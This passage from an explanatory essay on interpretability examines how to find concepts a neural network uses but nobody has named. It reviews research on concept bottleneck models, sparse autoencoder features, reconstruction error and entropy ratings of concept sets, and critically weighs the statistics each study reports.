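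The researchers also tested two real tasks. The first was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, using positive sentiment, negative sentiment and sentiment intensity. Positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but both rise with intensity. The second was to distinguish gulls from terns in 887 photographs, using white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. White upperparts and a gull-like shape tend to occur together, but a solid wing pattern tends to occur with white upperparts and without a gull-like shape.

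For each task, they trained one bottleneck model with the first two concepts and another with all three. Adding the third concept lowered the average frustration score from 0.045 to 0.005 for headlines and from 0.068 to 0.006 for birds. Accuracy rose from 72.8 to 80.5 per cent for headlines and from 63.9 to 75.5 per cent for birds, but neither increase was statistically significant.

The reduction in the score had a p-value of 0.0488 in both tasks, only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Each result comes from comparing ten pairs of models, trained on different but overlapping parts of the data. With ten pairs, this statistical test can produce only certain p-values, and the next one up is 0.064. Because the data overlap, the ten comparisons are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

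The larger limitation is that the experimenters knew which concept was missing. They chose sets of three concepts that already had the conflicting pattern, removed one concept and put it back. They did not report whether the feature with the strongest conflict resembled the removed concept, which someone looking for an unknown concept would need to know. They also did not add a third concept that did not conflict, to check whether any extra concept would lower the score.

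### Features that nobody can explain

The frustration test takes its candidates from a sparse autoencoder, so it can find only concepts that the autoencoder has separated out. One could also skip the test and look directly at the many features that are hard to explain.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 16,384 features from one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9b. Three other language models wrote explanations of each feature from passages that activated it. Three interpretability researchers then inspected a small sample, and a classifier extended each researcher's judgements to the remaining features. By this method, 45 to 51 per cent of the features were classed as having a good explanation, 5 to 9 per cent as having explanations that missed a pattern in the wording or context, and 43 to 46 per cent as "noisy", with no coherent pattern.

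Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the autoencoder rather than the models that write the explanations. But "noisy" means that an expert saw no pattern in 20 passages, usually after about a minute. An expert could also see no pattern in passages that share an unnamed concept. Even with the solutions to study, the grandmasters did not immediately see what AlphaZero's puzzles had in common.

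The percentages are also uncertain. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a more careful set for 233 features, using a score on which 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's between 0.23 and 0.29. Only 18 to 24 per cent of the features that the experts labelled themselves were noisy, although the features they labelled were not a random sample.

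Some strange features are by-products of the autoencoder. One responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Together, the two features suggest that the autoencoder had split an ordinary spelling pattern in an arbitrary place. Someone who studied only the first might wonder why the model needed such an odd category.

Other features become clear on closer inspection. One expert rejected "missing" as an explanation for one feature because few passages seemed to fit it, then noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and changed their mind. Kim and colleagues warn that the suggested explanation may have influenced this judgement. A fair check would test whether "missing" predicts the feature's activity on new passages.

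Features may be even harder to explain in scientific models. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 141 features from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. In each trial, a judge had to find the one example that did not belong with four that activated the feature. Only 61 features passed the weaker of two standards, which required the judge to do better than chance. The other 80 might be noise, or the judge might not know enough biochemistry to see what the examples share.

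### Can one trust the features themselves?

An unexplained feature is evidence of an unnamed concept only if it reflects the network's own structure. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover the true features from artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

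Almost all the features they recovered were common. Specialised concepts would probably be harder to recover, because a concept that matters in only a few chess positions or a few kinds of tumour would be rare in the training data.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts random. One version fixed the features' directions, another let the directions move only slightly from random starting points, and a third fixed the patterns of activity. These autoencoders scored up to 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A convincing explanation of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is one of the network's own concepts.

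The result counts less against the version whose directions could move, because those directions still had considerable room to learn. Each had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but it could also have a similarity of about 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that starting point.

A proof in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows why accurate reconstruction does not establish that an autoencoder's features are concepts the network has. Suppose a signal always lies along one direction, v. An autoencoder can rebuild it exactly from two features that lean 80 degrees away from v on opposite sides, because their sideways parts cancel out. Another autoencoder can do the same with two features that lean in a different plane, and no feature in one autoencoder has a similarity above about 0.03 with any feature in the other.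 A researcher could mistake any of the four features for a new concept, although the network has only v.

### What an autoencoder leaves out

Even a good autoencoder fails to reconstruct part of the activations, and an unnamed concept could be in that part. Engels, Smith and Tegmark examined this error in Gemma and Llama models in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They found that a linear formula could predict about half of it from the original activations, though the share varied widely between autoencoders.

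As the autoencoders grew, the predictable part of the error shrank, which suggests it contained features the smaller ones had not yet learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part. The one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less well than the other did, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable.

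The predictable part is therefore the better place to look for missing concepts that correspond to directions. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) starts from the same idea and trains autoencoders on material from a single field, which should make that field's specialised features less rare. The unpredictable part may contain no such features. Removing it still harmed the model's predictions about as much as one would expect from its size. But the autoencoder's own output could predict half of that part's variance, so some of it may be a by-product of the method.

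Reconstruction can be much better on other kinds of data. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16 active features left 2.7 per cent of the variance unexplained in one model of the Earth's surface and 8.4 per cent in another. Random directions left 22 and 47 per cent unexplained, so training the directions made a large difference here.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations with little error and still miss an important concept. Suppose a concept appears in one input out of every thousand, and contributes as much to the activations on that input as everything else does on a typical one. It would account for only about 0.1 per cent of the total variance, so missing it completely would barely affect the autoencoder's reconstruction score.

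### Rating a list of concepts in advance

Some researchers try to judge a concept set before they train a model on it. Accuracy after training can be a poor guide to the set's quality. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* by building bottleneck models with deliberately absurd concepts, either terms from Roman law or random strings of letters. The models still identified more than 85 per cent of pictures in a collection with 100 classes.

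These models calculate each concept value as a weighted sum of the activations, and each class score as a weighted sum of the concept values. Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to one, so with enough concepts the model can work as if the concept layer were not there. When the researchers added a non-linear step before the concept values, random strings reduced accuracy by about 25 percentage points, to around 60 per cent, which is still far above the 1 per cent expected from guessing.

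Tapli and colleagues propose a rating that does not require training a bottleneck model. A vision-language model, which can compare pictures with text, scores how well each concept matches a picture. The method keeps the 100 best matches and converts their scores into shares p that add up to 1. It then calculates the entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₀₀ ln p₁₀₀)

If all 100 concepts match equally well, H is about 4.61. H is lower if a few match much better than the rest, and Tapli and colleagues take a lower H as a sign that the set is suitable. With a vision-language model called SAIL, H for the 100-class collection was 3.66 with relevant concepts and 4.50 with concepts from Roman law. The results for bird photographs depended on the model.

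| Average entropy, bird photographs | SAIL | CLIP | FLAIR | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird attributes | 4.305 | 4.456 | 4.459 | 4.463 |
| Roman-law terms | 4.491 | 4.422 | 4.533 | 4.534 |
| Random strings | 4.553 | 4.542 | 4.577 | 4.491 |

In CLIP, concepts from Roman law match birds better than bird attributes do. Tapli and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that the separation between relevant and irrelevant concepts is consistent across models.

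They also tested whether the rating could remove bad concepts from a set in which a quarter were random strings. Random strings made up 17.9 per cent of the concepts removed using entropy, compared with 13.7 per cent of those removed at random. Random removal should give about 25 per cent on average, so the percentages may measure something else. If they are what they appear to be, more than four-fifths of the concepts removed using entropy were real bird attributes.

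Even a reliable version of this rating would not detect a missing concept. It measures how sharply the listed concepts match the pictures, and they can match sharply even when the list leaves out something essential. A list in which only "bird" matched the photographs would have very low entropy but could not distinguish a gull from a tern. The vision-language model also needs every concept in words, which rules out unnamed ones.

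### Turning a candidate into a concept

Suppose a feature in the bird network becomes active on some photographs, and nobody can tell what those photographs have in common. It might be the unnamed tail posture, a mixture of familiar attributes or noise. A researcher could first train several autoencoders from different random starting points and see whether a similar feature appears each time. If it does, the researcher could then run the usual checks: whether a short formula over known attributes predicts the feature, whether changing it changes the predicted species, and whether it behaves the same way on photographs from another collection.

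Changing the picture would test more directly what the feature responds to, but someone has to describe the change first. For example, nobody could ask for a picture with a different tail posture without at least a rough idea of what the posture was. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) runs this kind of test for known concepts, by changing one attribute in an artificial image and checking whether the matching features respond. Its results depend on the quality of the human labels.

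Birders might learn that idea from photographs on which the feature is strongly active or inactive, as in the teaching tests with AlphaZero's concepts. If they can then sort new photographs, they can name the posture, and annotators can add it to the concept layer.

The gull and tern experiment offers an inexpensive way to find out whether the frustration test can start this process. One team could remove the solid wing pattern from the concept set and find the feature that conflicts most with the remaining two concepts. A second team, not told what was missing, would see only the photographs on which that feature was most and least active. If the second team identified the wing pattern more often from these photographs than from photographs selected in the same way for random features, the test would have shown which concept was missing.
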